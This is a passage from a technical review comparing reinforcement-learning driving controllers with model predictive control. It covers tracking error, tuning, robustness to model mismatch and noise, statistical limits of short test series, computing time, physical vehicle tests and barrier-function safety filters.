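The ranking changed when the simulated car differed from the model. Lin and colleagues replaced the simple model with a detailed one of a Toyota Prius that included a 0.2-second delay and the engine's power limit, and they let the car in front vary its speed. MPC's cost was 52% higher than the policy's on a highway schedule, 22% on an aggressive one and 7.5% in city driving. In a separate test with the simple model, a 0.4-second delay made MPC oscillate, while the policy settled.

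The policy had a lower total cost than MPC, but it came closer to the car in front on all three schedules, which matters for safety. Its largest shortfalls from the desired gap were 0.9, 1.3 and 2.2 m, compared with 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 m for MPC. MPC held the gap more tightly through much harsher changes in acceleration, which the cost penalised as heavily as gap errors. With more weight on the gap, MPC might have had the lower total cost.

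Lin and colleagues also left hard constraints out of both controllers, because reinforcement learning could not guarantee that they would be met. This made the costs comparable but removed the main reason for using MPC. With a minimum gap as a hard constraint, MPC would have rejected any plan with a smaller predicted gap. The study therefore compares how well the two methods minimise a cost under good and bad models, but does not show how often either would break a limit.

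### Tracking accuracy and tuning

Sabaa and Emam ran a more detailed comparison on path following. Their MPC controller predicted five seconds ahead using the same kinematic equations as the simulator. They tested it and the learned policy on the S-curve from 30 starting states, up to 1.5 m to either side of the path, up to 11 degrees off its direction and at 2 to 6 m/s. The root mean square lateral error averaged 0.387 m for the policy and 0.520 m for MPC, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither left the corridor, which extended about 5 m to each side of the path. Of two simpler feedback controllers, one left it in five runs and the other in four.

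The policy's error was similar across ten training runs with different random seeds, averaging 0.336 m with a standard deviation of 0.036 m. However, its error varied more between starting points than MPC's did, with a standard deviation of 0.190 m compared with 0.120 m.

The two controllers had different objectives. The MPC cost function penalises a lateral error of 0.3 m as much as turning the front wheels at 0.076 rad/s, about a fifth of the permitted rate. The policy's reward has no penalty for steering rate and only a small one for steering angle. The policy could therefore correct a starting offset quickly with little penalty, while the MPC cost function favoured a gentler correction. The track is only 52 m long, so the first few seconds have a large effect on the average.

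Sabaa and Emam had taken the MPC weights from common practice. To see how much the weights mattered, they sampled 30 other sets and ran each on the benchmark drive, which starts half a metre off the path:

| Controller | Root mean square lateral error | Net energy used |
|---|---|---|
| MPC, default weights | 0.474 m | 16.79 kJ |
| Policy | 0.314 m | 25.92 kJ |
| MPC, best of 30 sets for tracking | 0.309 m | 20.59 kJ |
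| MPC, best of 30 sets for energy | 0.719 m | 15.84 kJ |

With the best tracking weights, MPC was as accurate as the policy and used 21% less energy, even though its cost function, unlike the policy's reward, had no energy term. The 5 mm difference in their tracking errors is not meaningful, because two implementations of the default MPC differed by 21 mm when solving the same problem.

On this drive, then, the MPC's default weights account for all of the policy's advantage in tracking. The retuned MPC had the benefit of being judged on the same drive used to select its weights. It might do less well over the 30 starting points, where the comparison used the default weights. The policy had a similar benefit, since it had trained on the same S-curve for most of its 450,000 steps, which total more than 12 hours of simulated driving.

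Training choices also affected the policy in ways that tracking error did not measure. Sabaa and Emam compared four training schedules of equal length. Tracking errors were all between 0.312 and 0.379 m, but net energy ranged from 27 to 64 kJ.

Learning wins more clearly against a weaker baseline. In *Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration*, Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) trained a steering policy in the driving simulator CARLA. During training, the policy imitated a controller that added together the steering commands of MPC and a PID controller, but it could depart from those examples where actions it had tried itself earned more reward. In the tests, the car had to stay within 1.5 m of the path. The combined controller managed this at the speed it was tuned for but left the track at other speeds. The policy, which had trained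 at varying speeds, stayed on the track, including on a Monza-shaped circuit that was not used in training.

The teacher's failure probably has little to do with MPC in general. Its prediction model was linear and did not change with time, so it could be accurate only around one speed. At twice that speed, the same small heading error carries the car sideways twice as fast. Cornet avoided this problem by updating the model for the current speed at every step. Wu and colleagues still show that a policy can come to outperform a poor teacher.

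With better tuning, MPC can instead outperform a neural network that outputs driving commands directly. In *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU*, Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026) trained several controllers to follow a reference trajectory round a simulated oval at racing speed. In some, a neural network output the commands directly, as corrections to a simple feedback controller. In others, the network chose the weights in the MPC cost and the optimiser computed the commands. The reward penalised tracking errors, leaving the track and spinning. On a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for perfect tracking, the direct policies reached 0.72. MPC with learned weights reached 0.98 after a quarter as many driving steps, and tracked more accurately than MPC with hand-tuned weights.

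Part of this gap comes from the training method. The best result used SHAC, an algorithm that differentiates through the simulator to calculate how each command affects the reward. The same MPC structure trained with PPO scored only 0.79. SHAC did not help the direct policies, which scored 0.72 with either algorithm. MPC also had an advantage because its prediction model used the simulated car's exact parameters, and the direct policies were limited in how large a correction they could make. Even so, this is one of the fairer comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues gave all the learned controllers the same reward and searched for a good learning rate for each.

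### Outside the training conditions

On roads that the policy had not seen in training, the ranking in Sabaa and Emam's tests reversed. These errors are for MPC with its default weights and the policy without retraining:

| Track | MPC | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve, benchmark drive | 0.474 m | 0.314 m |
| Standard double lane change | 0.112 m | 0.197 m |
| Chicane | 0.135 m | 0.189 m |
| 30 random tracks, average | 0.163 m | 0.256 m |

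Neither controller left the corridor on any of these tracks, but the policy lost the accuracy lead it had on the S-curve. Both errors are smaller than on the S-curve because the new tracks have gentler bends. On the lane change and the chicane, the Stanley controller, a simple geometric steering rule, also beat the policy, with errors of 0.124 and 0.141 m.

On a road with uphill and downhill slopes of up to 3 degrees, by contrast, the policy's error hardly changed, while MPC's rose from 0.474 to 0.524 m because its prediction model did not account for slope. Adding a slope term to the model would address this, provided that the car can measure the slope.

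The policy had much more trouble with sensor noise. Sabaa and Emam added random errors to its inputs in proportion to each input's scale. At 2%, the level used in training, the tracking error was 0.369 m. At 5% it rose to 1.55 m, about five times the error without noise. For the lateral position, 5% means a typical error of 25 cm. Satellite positioning with correction signals is accurate to 10 to 20 cm, which Sabaa and Emam convert to about 3.6%. Realistic position noise therefore falls between the level the policy handled and the level at which it failed, and they tested no level in between. The 5% test was harsh on heading, with a typical error of 9 degrees, while ordinary sensors are accurate to 1 to 3 degrees. They report the noise test only for the policy, so it does not show which controller handles noise better.

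They then gave the simulated car a dynamic model with linear tyres. MPC kept its kinematic prediction model and had an error of 0.560 m, compared with 0.473 m for the policy without retraining. After another 100,000 training steps on the new model, the policy's error fell to 0.273 m, the lowest of all the controllers. MPC's prediction model was not updated, so comparing it with the retrained policy does not meet the condition of equal models. A fairer comparison is with a feedback controller designed for the dynamic model, which had an error of 0.438 m.

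The retrained policy's lateral acceleration peaked at 3.48 m/s², 39% above the limit of 2.5 m/s² that Sabaa and Emam had set for the kinematic model. They consider this acceptable because the tyres were still responding linearly. That is reasonable if the limit exists only to keep the kinematic model valid, since the dynamic model accounts for tyre slip. However, this acceleration requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.35. A dry road easily provides that, but the snow in Alsterda and colleagues' tests, with a coefficient of 0.25, would not.

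If the 2.5 m/s² limit is meant to protect passengers or leave a reserve of grip, the policy broke it. The policy's reward has no term for this limit. In the tightest part of the S-curve, a car that follows the path exactly at 5.6 m/s, rather than the permitted 4.8 m/s, reaches 3.48 m/s². Some of the improvement in tracking may therefore have come from using more grip. Sabaa and Emam do not report MPC's peak acceleration on the dynamic model, so it is unclear whether MPC stayed within the limit there. On the kinematic model, both controllers stayed below the limit in the benchmark drive.

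When the car started at its top speed of 8 m/s on the dynamic model, both controllers became unstable, with root mean square errors far above 5 m. The sharp bends of the S-curve demand a lot of grip at this speed, but MPC's model and constraints still assumed that the tyres never slip, and the policy had never trained at that limit.

### No failures in thirty runs

It is tempting to read zero corridor exits in 30 runs as evidence that a controller is safe. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing no failure in 30 runs is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result does not exclude at the usual 95% confidence:

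$$(1-p)^{30}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095.$$

A controller that leaves the corridor in almost one run in ten would still pass this test one time in 20. For larger numbers of runs, the failure rate that gives the same chance of passing is about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of runs without a failure.

The runs were also short. Thirty trips along a 52 m track total less than 1.6 km, and a failure rate of 9.5% would mean leaving the corridor about once every 550 m. Anyone would expect both controllers to do better than that in ordinary driving, where a car rarely starts 1.5 m off its path, but that expectation comes from other knowledge about the controllers, because 30 short runs can't establish it.

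Two perfect scores also say little about which controller is safer. Suppose the policy really fails in 5% of runs and MPC in 0.1%. The chance that both complete 30 runs without a failure is

$$0.95^{30}\times 0.999^{30}\approx 0.21,$$

so the test would miss a fifty-fold difference in safety about one time in five. The test did have some power to detect bad controllers, as the five and four failures of the simpler ones show.

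Any such bound applies only to the conditions that the team sampled. Sabaa and Emam used Latin hypercube sampling, which spread their 30 starting points evenly over the chosen ranges, so the calculation for independent random runs is only approximate. The limits of the ranges matter more, because the policy's perfect record did not extend to harder starts. When they started it up to 4.2 m from the path, it left the corridor in some runs even with a safety filter checking its commands, although some of those starts may have been impossible for any controller to recover from.

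The ten training seeds give an even weaker bound. If none of the ten trained policies fails, up to 26% of training runs could still produce a policy that fails.

### Computing time

The clearest advantage of learned policies in these studies is computing speed. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one of the larger gaps, with a learned policy that needs about a thirtieth as many arithmetic operations as its MPC baseline.

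| Study | What the time covers | Policy | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | one simulated drive, five-second horizon | 0.7 s | 181.7 s |
| Wu and colleagues | one lap | 145 s | 664 s |
| Sabaa and Emam | one command, compiled solver | 0.41 ms | 16.3 ms |
| *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* | one command | 0.21 ms | 13.2 ms |

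The ratios run from under 5 to about 260, and much of this spread comes from the software. Sabaa and Emam first solved their MPC problem with a standard package that took 118 ms on average and up to 165 ms, although a new command was due every 100 ms. They then compiled the same problem into faster code, which took 16.3 ms on average and at most 30.6 ms. This reduced the policy's speed advantage from a factor of nearly 290 to 40.

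Once the solver comfortably meets its deadline, a faster policy adds little safety. At 8 m/s the car travels 13 cm while the compiled solver runs and 80 cm between commands. The time saved matters more on cheap hardware, with larger vehicle models, or when a controller must issue commands hundreds of times a second. There is also less need for a fallback with the network, because its computing time is steady.

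### When limits and tracking conflict

Cornet's thesis is the most direct test of constraints among these studies. It compares three controllers that steer a simulated car near the limit of grip while a separate controller sets the speed. The first is MPC, which uses the same tyre model as the simulator and includes the stable-handling envelope's limits on yaw rate and sideways motion. The second is a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) purely to follow the path with little steering. The third is trained with Lyapunov Safe Actor-Critic (LSAC), which adds a safety cost for exceeding the stability limits and a condition from stability theory that is meant to bring this cost below a bound and keep it there.

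The first task was to change lanes every 50 m. SAC, LSAC and MPC did not differ significantly at 50 and 75 km/h. At 100 km/h the car had only 1.8 seconds for each change and had barely reached its new lane when the next change was due. At that speed SAC exceeded the yaw-rate limit by a wide margin in almost every lane change, although it tracked well and never lost control. MPC exceeded the limit slightly, and LSAC never did.

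SAC thus broke a limit that MPC nearly kept, but SAC had not been trained to keep it. LSAC, which used a similar network, did better than MPC. In this test, whether the limit was part of the objective mattered more than whether the controller was learned. MPC could exceed its limits slightly because Cornet had made them soft.

In the next test, a 1,000 kg car struck the rear of the controlled car from the side. SAC recovered from impacts at 12.6 and 14.4 km/h but spun after those at 16.2 and 18 km/h. MPC eventually returned to the path, but after the harder impacts it first slid across and off the road. LSAC counter-steered earlier and stayed closest to the path. Learned controllers also did better than MPC in *Race to Recovery* (2026). The best one recovered from 109 of 294 unstable starting states in simulation, while MPC recovered from about 43.

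On a race circuit 10 m wide, Cornet set the target speed so that following the centre line would use 80, 85 or 90% of the available grip. Keeping within the stability limits was dangerous at the higher speeds, where both MPC and LSAC took the bends so wide that the car left the road. Both controllers still satisfied their constraints, because the designer had not included the road edge. SAC drifted round the bends and followed the path more closely than either, but at a lower speed.

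Cornet then added the road edge to both controllers. Cornet gave MPC a limit on lateral error that was much stiffer than its stability limits, so that it would give up stability before leaving the road. MPC improved only marginally because it reacted to the road edge too late. For LSAC, Cornet moved stability into the reward and made the road edge the constraint. This policy usually kept the car stable but, as intended, let it slide when it was about to run off the road.

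This is the best evidence among these studies that a learned policy can handle a conflict between limits better than MPC, but the result depends heavily on the MPC design. The optimiser looked one second ahead, about 25 m at the highest speeds, and could not brake. Brown and colleagues used a four-second horizon for a similar task. A policy can learn from consequences that appear long after the first second, even if its inputs describe only the next second of road. LSAC was also trained on this circuit, in both directions, for roughly 1,700 laps. Cornet acknowledges that a different prediction model or better tuning might have improved MPC. He did not test any of the controllers with a changed friction coefficient.

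*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues, 2026) compares MPC with a policy trained using PPO to drive on its own through a simulated junction without traffic lights, where other cars arrived from several directions. When the policy was tested at a motorway merge without retraining, MPC performed substantially better than the policy.

The MPC problem had no explicit limit at the road edge and no hard constraint against collisions, so MPC's advantage over the PPO policy is not proof that hard constraints work. Its stated constraints were the vehicle model and the permitted range of steering and acceleration. A separate rule slowed the car to a stop when a predicted collision was too close in time, and the cost function penalised distance from a reference path. MPC probably did better because it had a drivable path to follow and a model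 of how the car could follow it, both of which the PPO policy had to learn from experience.

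## How have learned controllers behaved on physical vehicles?

Simulators leave out some physical effects and model others slightly wrong, such as lag in the steering motor or dust on the road. Any of these errors can cause a vehicle to exceed a limit that it kept in simulation. Researchers have run learned controllers on vehicles ranging from model racing cars to a two-tonne off-road machine. They have seldom tested MPC on the same vehicle, so most of the tests show whether a policy works outside the simulator, but not whether MPC would have kept the limits better.

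### From simulator to vehicle

Policies for physical vehicles usually train in simulation and then drive without further training, so the simulator has to match the vehicle. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) recorded an expert driving a one-eighth-scale electric model racing car for 36 minutes. They adjusted the simulator's parameters until the simulated car reproduced the recorded motion. They then trained the policy with PPO for 120 million steps of 0.05 seconds, or 69 days of simulated driving.

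They also modelled the actuators. When a controller requests a steering angle $\delta_{\text{ref}}$, the wheels need time to reach it:

$$\dot\delta=\frac{\delta_{\text{ref}}-\delta}{T_\delta}.$$

After a sudden change in the requested steering angle, the wheels complete 63% of the change within the time constant $T_\delta$. A policy trained with this lag learns to start steering earlier. When the lag was left out of training, the policy steered late on the real track and its average lap took 18% longer.

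Domain randomisation deals with the errors that remain. At the start of each simulated run, the simulator multiplies selected parameters by random factors close to 1, so the policy trains on many slightly different cars. Czechmanowski and colleagues drew the factors from a normal distribution, tried standard deviations of 0, 2, 5 and 10%, and drove 20 laps with each policy. When friction varied more in training, the real car tended to lap more slowly, and it strayed off the track less.

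The policy receives only the present state and the track ahead, so it can't estimate the floor's friction and has to drive in a way that suits the whole range used in training. With a standard deviation of 10%, about one training run in 44 has at least 20% less friction than the nominal car, which lowers the possible cornering speed by 11% or more. With a standard deviation of 2%, the same share of runs have at least 4% less friction, which lowers cornering speed by only about 2% or more.

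Randomisation has an effect that resembles the margin in robust MPC, but it gives no guarantee covering every error up to a stated size. The policy maximises its average reward over the sampled cars, so it may leave the track in the few slipperiest runs if driving slowly enough for them would lose more reward across all the others.

Czechmanowski and colleagues found that varying all the car's parameters, including its mass and weight distribution, led to slower laps and larger excursions than varying friction alone. For their main test they varied only friction, by 2%. They concluded that randomisation can't make up for an inaccurate model.

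Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy to command the wheel speed directly and another to command its rate of change, which prevents sudden jumps in the commanded speed. The two earned similar rewards in simulation, but the first did much worse on the real track, which was only 1 m wide. It often went more than 20 cm over the edge and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

### Racing against MPC

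The same model car allows a direct comparison with an optimiser. Czechmanowski and colleagues built an MPC controller that maximised progress along the track, as the policy did, and predicted with the same vehicle model that the simulator used. It looked 2.67 seconds ahead, almost half a lap, and they tuned its weights for the best performance. The human driver had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars and practised for two hours. Each controller, and the human, drove 20 laps of a 17 m circuit:

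| Driver | Fastest lap within the track | Average lap | Off-track measure, per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5.561 s | 5.768 s | 0.00216 m·s |
| Policy trained without actuator lag | 6.430 s | 6.785 s | 0.00118 m·s |
| MPC | 5.639 s | 5.804 s | 0.00083 m·s |
| Human | 5.847 s | 5.939 s | 0.01970 m·s |

The off-track measure adds up the car's distance beyond the track edge over the time it spends there, so a brief large excursion can give the same value as a long small one. The policy's figure is equivalent to being 1 cm over the edge for 0.22 seconds per lap, compared with 0.08 seconds for MPC and about 2 seconds for the human.

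The policy's fastest lap beat MPC's by 0.078 seconds, or 1.4%. Average lap times differed by only 0.036 seconds. Individual lap times varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.10 seconds for the policy and 0.17 for MPC, so chance could easily explain the difference in averages. The policy's off-track measure was 2.6 times MPC's.

Neither controller had a hard limit at the track edge. The MPC problem treated the edge as a soft constraint. In training, the policy lost 1 point for crossing it, as much as it earned from 1 m of progress, and had to restart elsewhere on the track. Different penalties might have reversed the controllers' ranking on either measure. The slow policy trained without actuator lag strayed less than the fast one, which suggests that much of the difference in excursions comes from how close to the limit of grip each controller drives. Motion-capture cameras gave both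 controllers near-perfect measurements of the car's position, and the test took place on the only track where the policy had trained.

### A better objective

Drone racing has supplied the best-known explanation of why learned controllers win at the limit. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a policy with two MPC controllers. One tracked a time-optimal trajectory computed in advance. The other used contouring control, which rewards progress along a path and penalises distance from it but leaves the timing free. The policy had no path at all. At each step its reward was

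$$r_k=\lVert g_k-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g_k-p_k\rVert-0.01\,\lVert\omega_k\rVert,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. A collision cost 10 points and finishing earned 10. The share of successful attempts was:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a simple model | 44% | 76% | 100% |
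| Simulator with a detailed model | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

Song and colleagues then ran two experiments to find the cause. In the first, they trained a policy on exactly the tracking cost that MPC minimised. MPC tracked more accurately than this policy in both simulators, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. In the second, they used the same learning algorithm with two different objectives and no domain randomisation. On the detailed model, the policy trained to track the trajectory failed, while the policy trained on progress through the gates passed all of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning had outperformed MPC because it could optimise a better objective.

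The choice of objective affects how the drone responds to errors. The time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust throughout, so none is left to correct errors. If the drone falls behind schedule, the tracking cost favours catching up, which can make it cut a corner and hit a gate. The progress reward does not tie the drone to a schedule. In the experiments, it also led the drone to pass nearer the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

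The argument for learned control is weaker on the road than in racing. A low-level driving controller has to track a reference, and MPC did this better than the policy. The reference also includes safety decisions that a gate-racing drone doesn't need, such as which lane to use and when to give way. A policy that is free to ignore the reference needs all of these in its reward, and designers often get this wrong, as the published driving rewards tested by Knox and colleagues show.

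A more cautious reference can also make a tracking controller reliable. In earlier work that Song and colleagues cite, another team tracked the time-optimal trajectory at reduced thrust on a real drone and succeeded every time, at 6.12 seconds a lap. The learned policy averaged 5.35 seconds but failed in 15% of attempts. It later completed all 15 laps in a test with a more powerful drone, so its failure rate is uncertain. The reduced-thrust result shows that much of the tracker's failure came from an overly aggressive reference, which an engineer can fix by giving up some speed.

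The racing car results fit this explanation, because MPC had almost the same objective as the policy and the difference in average lap time nearly disappeared. The drone's "better objective" was also better for winning races. It penalised a collision by deducting the equivalent of 10 m of progress, and it included no constraint that the drone had to satisfy.

### Low tracking error and a collision

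Yang and colleagues tested the opposite danger, a controller that tracks its reference too closely. They ran vehicle-in-the-loop tests, in which a physical vehicle carries out the commands while software simulates the surrounding traffic. The vehicle, a 940 kg electric car, started at 60 or 80 km/h and had to follow a reference trajectory past one stationary and one moving car.

They compared the policy trained with the epigraph form against PPO-Lagrangian, DDPG-Lagrangian and a hand-designed controller based on barrier functions, which steers the car away from limits as it approaches them. Each drove once in each of six scenarios. The figures are tracking costs, so lower is better:

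| Scenario | Epigraph policy | PPO-Lagrangian | DDPG-Lagrangian | Barrier controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, lane change | 5.67 | 5.79, violation | 8.54 | 6.72 |
| II, lane change | 5.23 | 6.54 | 8.43 | 6.58 |
| III, overtaking | 4.86 | 0.93, violation | 11.94, violation | 8.75, violation |
| IV, overtaking | 4.53 | 1.92 | 12.56 | 9.40 |
| V, straight over a junction | 2.94 | 2.79, violation | 8.80 | 9.37, violation |
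| VI, left turn at a junction | 3.71 | 11.64, violation | 9.76, violation | 6.97 |

The epigraph policy broke no constraints. PPO-Lagrangian broke constraints in four scenarios, and DDPG-Lagrangian and the barrier controller each did so in two. PPO-Lagrangian had the lowest cost of all 24 runs, 0.93 in Scenario III, because it followed the reference straight into the stationary car. It did the same in Scenario V, where it again had the lowest cost, so ranking the controllers by tracking error alone would put it first in both scenarios despite the collisions.

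Scenario IV differs from Scenario III only in the speed of the moving car. In Scenario IV, the same PPO-Lagrangian policy passed both cars safely, with a lower tracking cost and slightly more clearance than the epigraph policy. Whether it avoided the stationary car therefore depended on the speed of the moving one. If Scenario IV had been the only test, PPO-Lagrangian would have looked like the best of the four controllers.

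The barrier controller's failures show that hand-designed safety methods can break constraints too. It crossed the road boundary in Scenario III, and in Scenario V it tried to avoid the moving car by steering in the direction the car was travelling. Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to its difficulty with fast vehicle dynamics.

A run without a violation can still come close to one. With the epigraph policy, the car's outline could always have grown by at least 23% before touching anything, or about 19 cm at the sides and 30 cm at the ends. The margin was only 3% for DDPG-Lagrangian in Scenario IV and 4% for the barrier controller in Scenario II, which is 2 to 5 cm depending on the direction.

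When Yang and colleagues repeated Scenario I three times with the epigraph policy, the paths differed by 5 to 9 cm on average. If the other controllers vary as much, a second attempt at those close passes could have ended in contact. The team did the repeated runs while still setting up and debugging the experiment. The comparison itself had one run per controller and scenario.

Six runs without a violation are also weak evidence of a low failure rate. A controller that fails in 39% of such scenarios would pass six in a row one time in 20. Each method had only one training seed, so the results are for three particular networks and may not hold for the methods in general. Yang and colleagues assumed that the car received the positions of the other vehicles without delay or loss.

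No MPC controller took part in these tests, which is their most important gap for a comparison with optimisation. MPC with an obstacle constraint would have rejected a predicted path through the stationary car, as long as another feasible path existed and the solver found it in time. The tests can't show how often it would have found one, or how large its tracking error would have been.

### Recovering from a skid

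*Race to Recovery* studies how to regain control of a skidding car, a condition outside the range where most low-level controllers operate, and describes tests in simulation and with a one-tenth-scale model car. In simulation, its best policy recovered from 109 of 294 skids, while MPC recovered from 43. The Stanley controller recovered from 38, including four on which MPC failed. The MPC model left out how braking and acceleration reduce a tyre's sideways grip, because the full tyre model would have taken too long to solve. *Race to Recovery* does not claim that its policy would beat the best MPC designed for drifting.

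The policy learned to race before it trained on recovery. A policy trained only for racing recovered from 95 of the simulated skids, and one trained only for recovery recovered from 94. Giving the recovery-only policy a wider range of starting skids lowered its recoveries to 87. Learning to race apparently taught the policy how to control a sliding car, but training on more varied dangerous starts did not.

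For the physical tests, the team fitted 29 simulator parameters to the real car and trained the policy again. They modelled the lag in steering and speed, and varied the actuator limits and the four most influential tyre parameters with a standard deviation of 5%. Before each run, recorded commands threw the car into a skid on a smooth epoxy floor, and then the controller took over. To succeed, it had to bring the car back to stable, straight driving within a lane 2.2 m wide. Only Stanley served as a baseline:

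| Typical state when the controller took over | Policy | Stanley |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: 6° of sideslip, rotating at 45° per second | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Medium: 19° of sideslip, rotating at 92° per second | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard: 28° of sideslip, rotating at 120° per second | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With 179 runs, this is the best-replicated physical comparison among these studies, and the policy's advantage over Stanley is far too large to be chance. But Stanley controls only steering, and the team had it hold the speed at which the skid began, so it could not brake or accelerate to regain control as the policy could. Some of the policy's advantage therefore comes from also controlling speed. The physical tests give no direct evidence about MPC.

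The policy still failed in 16 of its 89 runs. The team chose the three skids to produce a mixture of successes and failures, so this rate does not estimate how often the policy would fail on a road. All the runs were on a straight lane at about 3 to 4 m/s, with cameras measuring the car's motion.

### Full-size vehicles

Most tests on full-size vehicles have been demonstrations without a competing controller. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example with explicit safety constraints. The system starts with several candidate paths that ignore traffic. One network estimates the cost of following each path, and another steers and accelerates along the lowest-cost path while keeping the vehicle away from other vehicles and the road edge.

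In training, Guan and colleagues penalised the square of each constraint violation and raised the penalty's weight by 10% every 10,000 updates. Their convergence proof lets the weight grow without limit, but training ended after 200,000 updates, when the weight had risen less than sevenfold. They acknowledge that the policy has no strict safety guarantee, partly because training can only check a sample of the possible states. They therefore added a safety filter, which checked the next five steps and changed the command if necessary.

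Guan and colleagues tested the system on a Chana CS55 passenger car at a real junction, using simulated traffic and signals to comply with the law. The car made nine runs, three each for turning left, going straight and turning right, and crossed every time without a collision or a traffic offence. In further left turns, a person twice turned the steering wheel the wrong way, and the system recovered both times. When they added larger errors to the measured positions, the steering became more erratic but the car stayed stable. Because the filter was part of the system, the runs don't show how often the policy alone would have caused a collision.

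Guan and colleagues compared their system with other controllers only in simulation. MPC chose the same path and gave similar commands, but took about a second per decision, whereas the networks took under 10 milliseconds. They used a general-purpose solver for MPC, and Sabaa and Emam's sevenfold speed-up from compiling their MPC problem suggests that some of this gap was avoidable. In 100 simulated crossings, the full system had no collisions, while a policy trained only with +100 for crossing safely and −100 for a collision had 31. A rule-based controller also avoided collisions but took 24 seconds to cross on average, compared with 8 for the learned system.

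Another way to run a learned policy on a real car is to let a conventional controller handle the vehicle's dynamics. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, trained a policy on the kinematic bicycle model and then trained a second network to predict four seconds of that policy's commands. On the road, the predicted commands drive a virtual car just ahead of the real one. A Stanley controller steers the real car along the virtual car's path, and a simple feedback law controls its speed. The virtual car waits if the real car falls too far behind, and moves two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

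In a single run on a closed 1.9 km route at up to 11 m/s, the real car's mean lateral error was 2.9 cm and its maximum, at the start, was 18.5 cm. Both errors are distances from the virtual car's path, not from the reference path that the policy was supposed to follow, so they show how well the conventional controller copied the virtual car. Steinecker and colleagues deliberately left the policy's own tracking error out of the evaluation.

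The method greatly reduces the effect of model mismatch in ordinary driving, because feedback on the real car corrects it. It helps less near the limit of grip. Steinecker and colleagues warn that the alignment may fail when the real car starts to slide, since the virtual car's tyres never slip. They suggest restarting the virtual car from the real car's position whenever the lateral error becomes too large. This would stop the controller from trying to follow a path the real car cannot drive, but it would not bring the car back inside its lane.

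In *TADPO*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) put a learned policy on a two-tonne off-road vehicle. The policy receives camera images and widely spaced waypoints, and must find its own way around obstacles between them. They trained it in simulation on its own experience and on demonstrations from a teacher policy that was given a more detailed path. The simulated vehicle was an ordinary car, while the real one steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, so the policy outputs a forward speed and a turning rate, and a lower-level controller controls the wheels.

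The simulations included several MPC-type planners, which generate many possible command sequences and choose the one that scores best. These planners reached the goal on every obstacle course when the simulation was paused while they calculated. They succeeded on only 25% of the courses when they had to decide in real time, with their computing time cut from about two seconds or more to roughly 0.12 seconds. Slow computation can therefore cause failure on a task this demanding. The policy needed 2 milliseconds per decision and succeeded on 85% of the courses.

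The policy was the only controller tested on the real vehicle. It completed an 800 m course without barrels, with steep ground and tight turns, averaging 3.4 m/s with a mean lateral error of 0.45 m. Wu, Song and colleagues then placed traffic barrels at random along a 120 m stretch and made 12 runs. The mean lateral error rose to 1.50 m, mainly because the vehicle had to leave the path to avoid the barrels. It covered 71% of the obstacle course on average, so at least four of the 12 runs ended early. Wu, Song and colleagues do not report how many runs ended in a collision.

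## Can optimisation be added to a learned policy to keep it within limits?

Guan and colleagues used a safety filter to check their trained network's commands at a real junction. An engineer can also place the policy inside an MPC controller, where the policy provides a candidate trajectory or sets the weights in the cost function, and the optimiser computes the command. Unlike a network on its own, both arrangements keep the limits as explicit inequalities while the car drives.

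### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ is a safety margin, positive while the car is safe and zero at the limit. Leng and colleagues turned such a margin into a training cost. A filter applies the same idea on the road. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, give its usual form, in which $u_\pi$ is the command from the policy:

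$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,u)\ge-\alpha h(s).$$

The filter picks the command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the policy's command. The condition allows the margin $h$ to shrink quickly far from the limit but not at all at the limit. If the condition holds throughout, the margin never falls below $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero. In many vehicle models, $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, so choosing the command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve within milliseconds.

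Take again the car that can brake at 5 m/s², at a distance $D$ from an obstacle. A suitable margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

$$h=D-\frac{v^2}{2\times 5},\qquad \dot h=-v\left(1+\frac{u}{5}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\le 5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right).$$

At 20 m/s, with $\alpha=1$ per second, the filter allows the following accelerations:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
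|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 10 m/s², more than the car can produce |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter leaves the policy's command unchanged at 100 m, but at 50 m it replaces a command to hold speed with braking at 2.5 m/s². Full braking always satisfies the condition as long as $h$ is not negative, so the small optimisation problem always has a solution. The designer still has to choose $\alpha$. A higher value makes the filter brake later and harder. The filter starts slowing a car travelling at 20 m/s at 80 m when $\alpha$ is 0.5, and at 50 m when $\alpha$ is 2.

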